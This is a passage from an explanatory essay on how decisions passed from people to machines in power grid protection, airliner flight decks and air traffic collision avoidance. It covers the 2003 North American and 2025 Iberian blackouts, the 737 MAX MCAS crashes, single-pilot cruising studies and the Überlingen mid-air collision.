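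Dy Liacco divided grid operation into three states. In the preventive state, every customer has power and the aim is to keep supplying them at low cost. In the emergency state, equipment is overloaded or the network is starting to break up, and cost becomes secondary. In the restorative state, some customers have lost power and the aim is to reconnect them quickly. He proposed local devices for instant responses in each state, a central computer for slower calculations, and operators who would work with the computer to adjust the rules that both followed. He argued for more automation because emergency decisions had to be both fast and correct, requirements that "practically rule out manual action".

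Operators react too slowly to protect a grid from short circuits. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current may rise to ten times its usual level, and because heating grows with the square of the current, the conductors heat a hundred times as fast. Nearby generators can also fall out of step in a fraction of a second. A relay and its circuit breaker can disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second, by which time an operator would barely have noticed the alarm.

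One common type, the distance relay, divides the voltage on the line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops, and the relay opens the breaker if the ratio falls below a set value. Engineers usually add a backup relay that covers a longer stretch and waits briefly before acting, in case the first one fails. Each relay applies this simple rule using only local measurements. Dy Liacco argued against sending all such decisions to a central computer, even if the technology allowed it, because a single failure could leave the entire grid unprotected.

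Local devices can each act sensibly on their own readings and still harm the network. An unexpected relay operation near Niagara Falls triggered the blackout of 9 November 1965, which affected 30 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Utilities responded by improving their control centres. Cohn and colleagues' interviewees recalled that utilities bought more advanced SCADA and software for contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if a given line or generator failed. These tools gave operators a much better view of the grid, but operators still made most emergency decisions.

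### August 2003

On 14 August 2003 operators at FirstEnergy, the utility that by then owned Dy Liacco's old company, lost that view. The trouble began in the area he had hoped to protect from major shutdowns. The final report of a joint American and Canadian task force (2004) found that the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. The operators did not realise this and took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

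Between about 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that had grown too tall. Relays disconnected each line, as they should have, and the power moved to other lines. The operators received telephone calls from outside about the trouble but were slow to grasp how serious it was. Shortly after 4:05, a backup relay on a fourth line measured high current and low voltage and disconnected it. A very heavy load had caused these readings, but the relay could not distinguish them from those of a short circuit. Over the next seven minutes or so, lines and power stations disconnected across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some 50 million people lost power.

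The task force concluded that the blackout could probably have been averted if operators had cut off customers using about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. That decision was still theirs, and they had most of an hour between the first line's failure and the fourth's. But unlike the relays, the operators needed the alarm screen to know when to act. A fallback that depends on a person's judgment also depends on the systems that inform that person, and here the alarms had failed without anyone noticing.

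### Why voltage is harder to share out

Frequency is the same across a whole network, but voltage differs from place to place, so a surplus in one province can't simply make up for a shortage in another. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing net work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

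A transmission line supplies reactive power of roughly $\omega C V^2$ and absorbs $\omega L I^2$, where $V$ is its voltage, $I$ its current, $C$ and $L$ its capacitance and inductance, and $\omega$ is proportional to frequency. When the line carries less current, it absorbs much less reactive power but still supplies almost as much, so the voltage rises. Voltage can therefore be too high on a lightly loaded grid even when every customer has enough power.

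Automatic regulators have long controlled the voltage at each conventional generator's terminals. Coordinating voltage across many generators and lines was harder, and limits in both theory and equipment slowed progress. Cohn and colleagues describe a series of voltage collapses in the 1980s in Sweden, Quebec, Belgium, France, Japan and the United States. Simulations had shown a stable system before the Swedish collapse of 1983. Engineers had left the relevant behaviour out of their models because they thought it unimportant, and faster computers could not correct that omission.

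### Spain's rules before April 2025

In the Spanish case, the handover to automated control was incomplete more because of rules than machinery. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes three arrangements for controlling voltage, none of which ensured a prompt automatic response across the grid.

Operating Procedure 7.4, which dated from 2000, required conventional plants, such as nuclear and gas-fired stations, to follow its reference for absorbing or supplying reactive power at least 75% of the time. It did not specify how quickly a plant should react to a change, and a plant that missed the 75% mark faced no economic consequence. A plant could comply and still miss the reference a quarter of the time, including when reactive power control was most needed.

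Many wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, keeping their reactive power in a constant ratio to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb 10 units at 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. A closed-loop controller would measure the voltage and make the plant absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response engineers can program, and ENTSO-E judged its recommended solutions already technically feasible. But in October 2025 a group of industry associations said that the law had not allowed renewables to take part in voltage control at the time of the blackout (Strategic Energy, 2025).

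The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff decided when to connect and disconnect them and did so by remote command, and each operation took time.

A generator's protection system, however, automatically disconnected it from the grid if the voltage at its terminals rose too high. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main transmission lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only slightly above Spain's limit before plants began to disconnect. Automatic systems could therefore disconnect a plant that was helping to hold the voltage down, but in many cases they were not permitted to make the plant do more to lower it.

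### Twenty-four seconds

Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 on the morning of 28 April 2025. Oscillations followed, in which distant parts of the European grid swung against each other. The French and Spanish operators damped them by following an agreed procedure, but this also reduced the load on transmission lines and so raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so staff had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. At 12:32, as the voltage climbed, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest by hand.

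The cascade then went as follows:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada, and the grid lost the reactive power that it had been absorbing.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 MW more went in several provinces, including Segovia, Huelva and Seville.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- By 12:33:21, protection had disconnected all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

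Each loss raised the voltage and pushed more plants towards their limits. Small installations, including household solar panels, also disconnected, according to data from one inverter company. Homes and businesses then drew more power from the main grid, but because of the pattern of flows, some transmission lines carried less power, which raised the voltage further.

Automatic load shedding operated in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it to correct a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in the continental European network in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638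 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Twenty-four seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the separation from France. Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed the problem and chosen a remedy in that time. Voltages had been unusual for more than an hour and a half beforehand, but operators spent part of that time on a different danger, and their response to it made the later one worse.

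### Whose failure was it?

Spain's government set up a committee, which reported in June 2025. According to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*, the committee found a combination of unstable voltage, oscillations and inadequate control of reactive power, rather than a single cause. By the government's account of the findings, Red Eléctrica had scheduled too little voltage-control capacity for the day, some conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some generators had disconnected when they should have stayed on.

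Red Eléctrica and the large utilities blamed each other. Red Eléctrica said that its planning had been sound and that the blackout would not have happened if conventional plants had met their obligations. The utilities, through their association Aelēc, replied that Red Eléctrica was responsible for voltage and had scheduled too few plants capable of controlling it. In the wider political argument, critics blamed Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear stations, while the government and some experts rejected the charge, as The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reported.

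A 49-member panel, chaired by experts from two operators unaffected by the blackout, published the final European report in March 2026. The report explicitly assigned no liability. Like the Spanish committee, ENTSO-E (2026) found many interacting factors: oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid cuts in output, and generators that disconnected. Its evidence partly supports every side but fully clears none of them. Some conventional plants had diverged from the reference they were supposed to follow, although some of them may have been exempt. Many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, and the manually operated reactors belonged to the grid operator.

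ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That is fair as a statement about the technology, but the panel's list of causes included the fixed power factor of renewable plants, and a plant that followed its instructions exactly could still let the voltage rise. The findings don't establish that different rules for renewables alone would have prevented the blackout, since several other defences failed in the same minute.

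Spain had been working on a new voltage procedure for several years when the blackout happened. Its regulator, the CNMC, approved the procedure in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout, which opened real-time voltage control to renewable plants. In the meantime, Red Eléctrica kept more conventional plants running as a precaution. ENTSO-E's recommendations of March 2026 went further, covering the permitted voltage range, how generators respond within it and the settings at which they disconnect. They also called for emergency defence plans that could handle fast voltage changes.

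## The airliner flight deck: autopilots, automatic landing and the size of the crew

An airliner's crew can switch the autopilot on and off, so the same decision can pass between pilot and machine several times in an hour, whereas a town's telephone exchange changed over once, at midnight, and the operators never got the work back. Most dates in the flight deck's history therefore mark when machines began to make a decision, rather than how often people still make it. Crew size has followed a separate timetable. An airline that removes a post such as the navigator's also gives up part of its fallback, because nobody can put a navigator back into the cockpit in mid-flight.

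### From holding level to flying the route

| Date | Step | Decision that passed to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Sperry's stabiliser, in a demonstration | How to move the controls to keep the aircraft level |
| 1933 | Autopilot on the Boeing 247 | Which small corrections will hold a chosen heading |
| 1965 | Automatic touchdown with passengers | When to raise the nose before landing, and how far |
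| Early to mid-1980s | Computer-managed flight | When to turn, climb or change speed along a programmed route |
| 1988 | Fly-by-wire on the Airbus A320 | How far to move the control surfaces, and whether to obey the pilot in full |

In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry, whose father Elmer made gyroscopes, flew a Curtiss flying boat low over the Seine near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out along a wing. The mechanic's weight would have tipped the aircraft, but a gyroscopic stabiliser kept it level. A spinning gyroscope holds its orientation as the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between the two measures the tilt. The stabiliser moved the control surfaces until that angle returned to zero. This was closed-loop control with level flight as its target. The pilot still chose the direction and height.

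Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, dates the effective start of automation in commercial aviation to the 1930s, citing the Boeing 247, which flew with an autopilot in 1933. An autopilot of that period could keep the wings level and hold a heading, which spared the pilot many small corrections on a long flight. But it could not navigate, so if the wind pushed the aircraft sideways, the aircraft drifted off its route until somebody worked out a new heading.

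Computers took over much of that work in the 1980s. Boy uses airline captain Etienne Tarnowski's description of automation as a set of nested loops. The autopilot in the innermost loop corrects one quantity, such as speed or heading, within about half a second. The next loop, guidance, dates from the early 1980s and handles several quantities together over about 15 seconds. The navigation loop around that dates from the middle of the decade and works over about a minute. Each loop sets the targets for the one inside it. The crew enters a route before departure, and the computer starts each turn along it without further input from the crew.

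Fly-by-wire extended automated control to manual flying. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends an electrical signal to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it beyond a fixed angle, however hard the pilot pulls. An autopilot operates only while the crew leaves it on, but these limits also apply when the crew flies by hand. Boeing instead let pilots of its 777, introduced in 1995, overcome the limits by pushing harder.

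According to Boy, when regulators certified the A320, many experts thought it was easier to fly, while others thought its automation was dangerous. He thinks both groups missed that the pilot's job had changed from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that controlled it. In his view, the trouble eased once the industry understood this.

### Landing without seeing the runway

Fog was the reason to automate landing, particularly in Britain, where the government set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945. Twenty years later, on 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, at Heathrow. Approval to land in thick fog took several more years.

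Two radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway. A transmitter beyond the far end sends out two overlapping signals, one with a 90-hertz tone and the other with a 150-hertz tone. The tones are equally strong along the centreline, but the 90-hertz tone is stronger to the pilot's left and the 150-hertz tone to the right. A receiver in the aircraft measures the difference, and the autopilot steers to bring it to zero. A second transmitter beside the runway uses the same method to mark a descent path of about three degrees. In the unit's early trials the steering beam wandered too much near the ground, so engineers laid magnetic cables along the approach. The cables became unnecessary once the transmitters improved.

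An aircraft can't follow the sloping beam all the way down. At 70 metres a second, a three-degree slope means sinking at about 3.7 metres a second, which would be a very hard landing, and the beam is in any case unreliable close to the ground. For the last 15 metres or so the autopilot uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the surface. It then carries out the flare, in which the nose comes up and the descent slows. A simple rule for the flare ties the rate of descent $v$ to the height $h$:

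$$v = \frac{h + b}{\tau}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5 seconds and $b$ is 3 metres. At a height of 15.3 metres the rule gives a descent rate of 3.66 metres a second, which matches the aircraft's existing rate, so the flare begins smoothly. The rate of descent then decreases with height, and the wheels touch at 0.6 metres a second about nine seconds later. Without $b$ the rate would fall towards zero with the height, and the aircraft would float along the runway without ever landing. The system must also close the throttles and, in a crosswind, swing the nose into line with the runway just before touchdown.

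Most large airliners have long been able to land automatically, but pilots still land most flights by hand. Measured by share of landings, automatic landing hasn't reached the halfway point after 61 years, so it belongs among the censored cases. Hand landing works well in clear weather and keeps pilots in practice. A busy airport would also handle fewer flights if it used automatic landing all day. Vehicles and other aircraft near the transmitters can distort the guidance beams, so controllers have to keep the area clear and leave wider gaps between arrivals.

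### Three channels and a sum that can mislead

A crew has plenty of time to take over if an autopilot fails at cruising height, but not if it fails ten metres above a runway in fog, so automatic landing equipment has to keep working after a fault. In a system with a single channel (a set of sensors, computer and connections to the controls), a fault could steer the aircraft into the ground. A system with two channels can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so all it can safely do is disconnect. With three channels, the system can follow the two that agree and continue the landing.

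Suppose each channel fails with probability $p = 0.0001$ in an hour, and that the failures are independent. The system loses its majority if two or three channels fail:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2 = 0.00000003$$

That is about one hour in 33 million, from equipment that individually fails once in 10,000 hours.

Under American and European rules for large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at around one in a billion for each hour of flight. If the aircraft depends on the three channels for a whole hour, the chance of losing two of them is about thirty times higher than that. But the dangerous period in a landing is perhaps the last half-minute. Each channel's chance of failing in that time is about 0.8 in a million, and the chance of losing two is about two in a trillion. This holds only if all three were working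 at the start, so the equipment tests itself before the approach.

The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the channels fail independently. If only one fault in a hundred strikes all three channels together, the system fails about once in a million hours, some 33 times the calculated rate, and adding a fourth identical channel would not help. A programming error, a shared power supply or a maintenance mistake can cause such a fault. In November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, and frozen, leaving both stuck at nearly the same reading. Because the two wrong sensors agreed, the computers' stall protection did not work, even though the third sensor was working.

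Designers respond by separating the wiring and using different processors, with software from different teams. But they can't prove a figure of one in a billion by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They and the regulator have to rely on analysis, and the result depends on who does it and what they assume about the pilots.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It did this without the pilots' approval and without notifying them, and Boeing had persuaded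 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set it off on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The crew trimmed the nose up and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times, until the aircraft hit the sea. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail. At their speed, the air loads kept them from turning the manual wheel far enough, and when they restored the power, MCAS acted again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

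Automatic landing needs three channels because it must keep working if one fails. The MAX could fly safely without MCAS, so two sensors would have been enough, with the software shutting itself off whenever they disagreed. Boeing did not consider this necessary because its safety assessment rated a malfunction in normal flight well below catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. American accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how crews would respond when several alarms went off at once, as they did on both flights. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

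Boeing did much of the checking itself. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work, and since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees had been authorized to approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA delegates because the engineers who know a system best usually work for its maker, and it could not hire enough specialists to repeat everything they do. But the employees in the unit answered to both Boeing and the FAA, and the FAA could decide what to check for itself only if it knew which parts were risky. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess it independently. The information the agency received was scattered across many documents.

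How far the crews were at fault remains in dispute. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the Ethiopian crew's actions, including flying at high speed. Even if they are right, the design relied on pilots as a fallback, and the manufacturer had told them too little.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The regulators let MCAS remain automatic, but the revised version compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and can't move the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

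### From five people to two

A flight across an ocean once needed five people in the cockpit. Boy gives the decades in which the posts disappeared:

| Post | Removed | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | 1950s | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves |
| Navigator | 1970s | Inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements |
| Flight engineer | 1980s | Automatic monitoring of engines and other systems |

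The changes were less orderly in practice. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) lists a crew of four for the de Havilland Comet of 1952, with one person serving as both radio operator and navigator, and still lists three for the Boeing 747-300 of 1983.

The navigator's job was the only one that a machine clearly took over. When the radio operator left, the pilots handled radio communications themselves. Boy notes that the flight engineer's work was split among the captain, the first officer and the electronics. Crew size therefore reflects both how much work machines do and how much the remaining crew can manage.

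The hardest fight was over the flight engineer's job. Until 1965 American rules required a flight engineer on aircraft above 80,000 pounds. The FAA then replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload, and two-pilot jets such as the DC-9 went into service. But the pilots' union insisted on a third crew member on some aircraft and threatened a national stoppage over the next generation of jets. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, whose findings the union agreed to respect. In July it reported that two pilots could safely fly the new aircraft and that adding a third person was not justified on safety grounds.

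Boeing had already built some 767s with a flight engineer's station, and converted them for two pilots. The Australian airline Ansett kept flight engineers on its 767s under an arrangement with its unions, so for some years some 767s flew with a crew of two and others with three. Two-pilot jets had been carrying passengers for more than 15 years, so the task force could look at their record, an advantage that later inquiries lacked. The 767 entered service in 1982, and new airliners still have two pilots 44 years later.

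### One pilot awake

Airlines carry more than two pilots on many long flights. An airline must add a third pilot if the planned duty period exceeds the limit for two, and a fourth if it exceeds the limit for three, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026). The extra pilots let the others rest. Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault want automation to make some of them unnecessary, and they applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow.

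Under their proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would still fly the take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would sleep for two hours or more while the other flew alone. This would be allowed only if the autopilot was working, there was no serious fault and no bad weather was expected. In February 2023 EASA ruled out airliners with only one pilot on board by 2030 but was considering solo cruising from 2027 (Aviación al Día, *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030*, 2023). In January 2025 it postponed that decision to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

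The study that EASA had commissioned, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), appeared that June. Rutten and his colleagues drew on a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two sets of simulator experiments. They concluded that it "can currently not be demonstrated" that cruising with one pilot in the cockpit is as safe as with two. The problems they found mostly concern what the second pilot does when nothing seems to be happening.

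When one pilot falls ill, the other notices. In a 1971 simulation, one pilot feigned subtle incapacitation, and the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could do as well across the full range of symptoms. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may stop this from working. Software can detect illogical commands, but a pilot at cruise may have no reason to give any command for long stretches. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would often be too late, and cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

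The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup just after waking. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and pilots in the simulator found it unrealistic to sit out a fixed recovery period while a colleague dealt with an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask.

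Nobody checks a lone pilot's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot at the controls picked the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot had come back. Toilet breaks are another obstacle, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours and the solo periods in the experiments lasted two and a half.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion might suggest. The experiments detected no effect of sleepiness on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but one experiment had few participants. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not a solo period had just ended early, but the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Rutten and colleagues could not assess the systems that manufacturers were developing, because the manufacturers had not supplied details. They established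 that equal safety is unproven, but not how much more dangerous solo cruising would be. Because the applicant must prove equal safety, that gap in the evidence is a reason to wait.

The standard of comparison, a flight deck with two pilots, is also weaker than it looks, because both pilots are not always awake. European rules already allow one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reported that, of 7,200 European pilots surveyed in August and September 2026, 76.8% said they had dozed off for a moment while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A pilots' union published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. A manufacturer could cite such figures to argue for giving pilots proper sleep in a bunk, but they are also a good argument against leaving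 one tired pilot alone. In the simulator study, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period.

Airbus has said that pilots could organise their time better and rest more. The financial saving would come from flying with two pilots where airlines now need three. Fortune's *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022) reported that Airbus was studying this possibility. An international council of planemakers was then pressing the United Nations' aviation body for a plan to allow one pilot at the controls in the quieter parts of a flight. The saving would depend on regulators allowing a crew of two to stay on duty longer. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not allow this, and so expected costs for equipment and training with little financial benefit.

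Pilots' unions oppose single-pilot operation at every stage of flight. The German union argues, in Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, that a lone pilot's workload in an emergency is far higher and that no system can yet make up for the loss of the last human in the cockpit. It also rejects moving the second pilot to a ground station, because of data link delays and the risk of hacking. The unions are defending jobs as well as safety, but the European study supports much of their technical argument. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that the world pilots' federation called the study's result "not a final verdict".

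Politics may have contributed to EASA's caution. Patrick Ky, who ran the agency for ten years, openly supported single-pilot flying, and the agency's position hardened after Florian Guillermet took over in 2024, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*. The agency decided to study "smart cockpits" first and leave solo cruising until later. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists even the smart-cockpit rules as on hold. Airbus had worked with Cathay Pacific towards reduced crews on long flights by 2025, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, but European rules still require two pilots on every passenger jet.

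### An automatic landing over Colorado

Small aircraft often fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapses there may be nobody on board who can land. Garmin, an American electronics company, designed its Autoland system for this case, and the FAA first certified it in May 2020, on a single-engined Piper. A passenger can start the system with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its actions to controllers in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway. It finds the runway by satellite navigation, so it doesn't need the radio beams used at large airports.

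Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, more than five years after certification. A Beechcraft King Air B200 was flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. At 23,000 feet the cabin lost pressure, and Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft with nobody hurt.

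Early reports, such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said that the pilot had passed out. Autoland had broadcast this over the radio, which probably explains the mistake. Later accounts, in Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* and heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, say that both pilots put on oxygen masks, stayed conscious and chose to leave the system engaged because conditions were complicated. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, reported that the operating company praised their judgment.

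The landing was a real test of the machine because it chose the airport and flew there without waiting for approval. It was a weaker test of the case Garmin had in mind, because two qualified people were watching and could have switched the system off at any moment. They left it on, trusting it with their own lives when they had an alternative. However, one success can't establish a failure rate, and evidence accumulates slowly for a system that acts only in rare emergencies. The landing also doesn't answer the European objection to solo cruising. An airliner with a lone pilot would need equipment that can detect even slight impairment in the pilot, and it might have to fly safely for hours to reach an airport while the other pilot woke up.

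## Air traffic: automatic collision avoidance and the attempt to automate controllers' work

Air traffic controllers are mainly responsible for keeping aircraft apart, often aircraft from different airlines or countries. They follow the traffic on radar and give pilots headings and altitudes by radio. In the 1980s the FAA tried to automate parts of this job in two ways. A computer on board each airliner would tell the pilots how to avoid a collision if the controller had failed to prevent one, and a new system on the ground would eventually take over much of the routine work of separating aircraft. By the end of 1993, airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry the onboard computer in American airspace. The FAA broke up the ground programme in June 1994, before controllers had used its software to separate any traffic.

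### From the Grand Canyon to a legal deadline

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in Arizona, killing 128 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Airlines and governments began looking for a device that would work as a last resort when controllers failed. According to an FAA booklet on the system they eventually adopted, the search took so long because of problems with earlier designs. The first designs worked without the other aircraft's cooperation, but two pilots could dodge the same way because neither knew what the other was doing. Later designs worked in staged encounters but would have produced too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost nothing.

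Engineers avoided this problem in the mid-1970s by using transponders, radios that answer a radar signal with an identifying code and often the aircraft's height. Every airliner and many small aircraft already had one. A computer that could interrogate these transponders from the air would protect the aircraft carrying it against most other traffic as soon as it was installed. A collision over San Diego in 1978 made the work more urgent, and in 1981 the FAA chose a design of this kind, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS.

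Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots, and an improved version for about 1,200 hours in 1987 that pilots could act on. In August 1986, between the two trials, an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. Congress responded in December 1987 by mandating TCAS. The FAA's 1989 rule set a deadline of the end of 1991, which Congress then extended to the end of 1993. TCAS entered full-time service in June 1990, so US airlines had about three and a half years from the first regular service to finish installing it, after more than three decades without a device good enough to mandate. Europe required TCAS from January 2000. After a 1996 collision near Delhi, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards,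 extended the requirement worldwide from 2003.

### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS works out the distance to a nearby aircraft from the time its transponder takes to reply. Successive replies give the closing speed, and TCAS then estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest:

$$\tau = 3600 \times \frac{r}{v}$$

Here $r$ is the distance in nautical miles and $v$ is the closing speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour. Two aircraft 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have

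$$3600 \times \frac{7.11}{710} \approx 36 \text{ seconds}$$

At a closing speed of 100 knots, the same distance would leave more than four minutes, and an alarm would be a nuisance. TCAS therefore sets its thresholds in time. At an airliner's cruising height, it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach, prompting the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare. At about 35 seconds, it issues an instruction such as "climb, climb", known as a resolution advisory. Both alerts also require the aircraft to be close in height or about to become so.

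TCAS also uses a minimum distance, because a time threshold alone would let one aircraft get too close while slowly overtaking another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, aircraft 35 seconds apart are separated by less than 0.6 of a nautical mile. At cruising height, the minimum is 1.1 nautical miles, and within it TCAS can order a manoeuvre however slowly the aircraft are closing.

To choose a direction, the computer models what would happen if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It assumes that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute. It picks the direction that gives more separation, unless the aircraft would have to cross each other's height and the other direction gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. In the about 30 seconds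 left after the pilots react, each aircraft moves about 700 feet up or down, which puts them about 1,400 feet apart.

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause a few new ones. TCAS depends on the other aircraft reporting its height accurately and on both pilots flying as the computers predict.

### Two orders over Überlingen

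Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany, and both planes were at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed second by second.

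A controller in Zurich who was responsible for both aircraft was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were altering the radar system, which disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict, and he did not know it was off. The main telephone lines were also out of service, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own alert had worked, saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The Zurich controller was meanwhile moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen.

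| Seconds before the collision | Controller | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | – | – |
| 36 | – | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot soon complies | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot starts to descend |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction to descend | – | The crew acknowledges it |
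| 22 | – | TCAS orders a faster descent | – |
| 13 | Does not hear the 757's report | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | – |
| 8 | – | – | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 0 | – | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the orders. According to the cockpit transcript in the appendices to the BFU report, a copilot with no assigned duty on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had resolved the conflict and went back to the Airbus. A call from the Airbus overlapped the 757's report that it was descending too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

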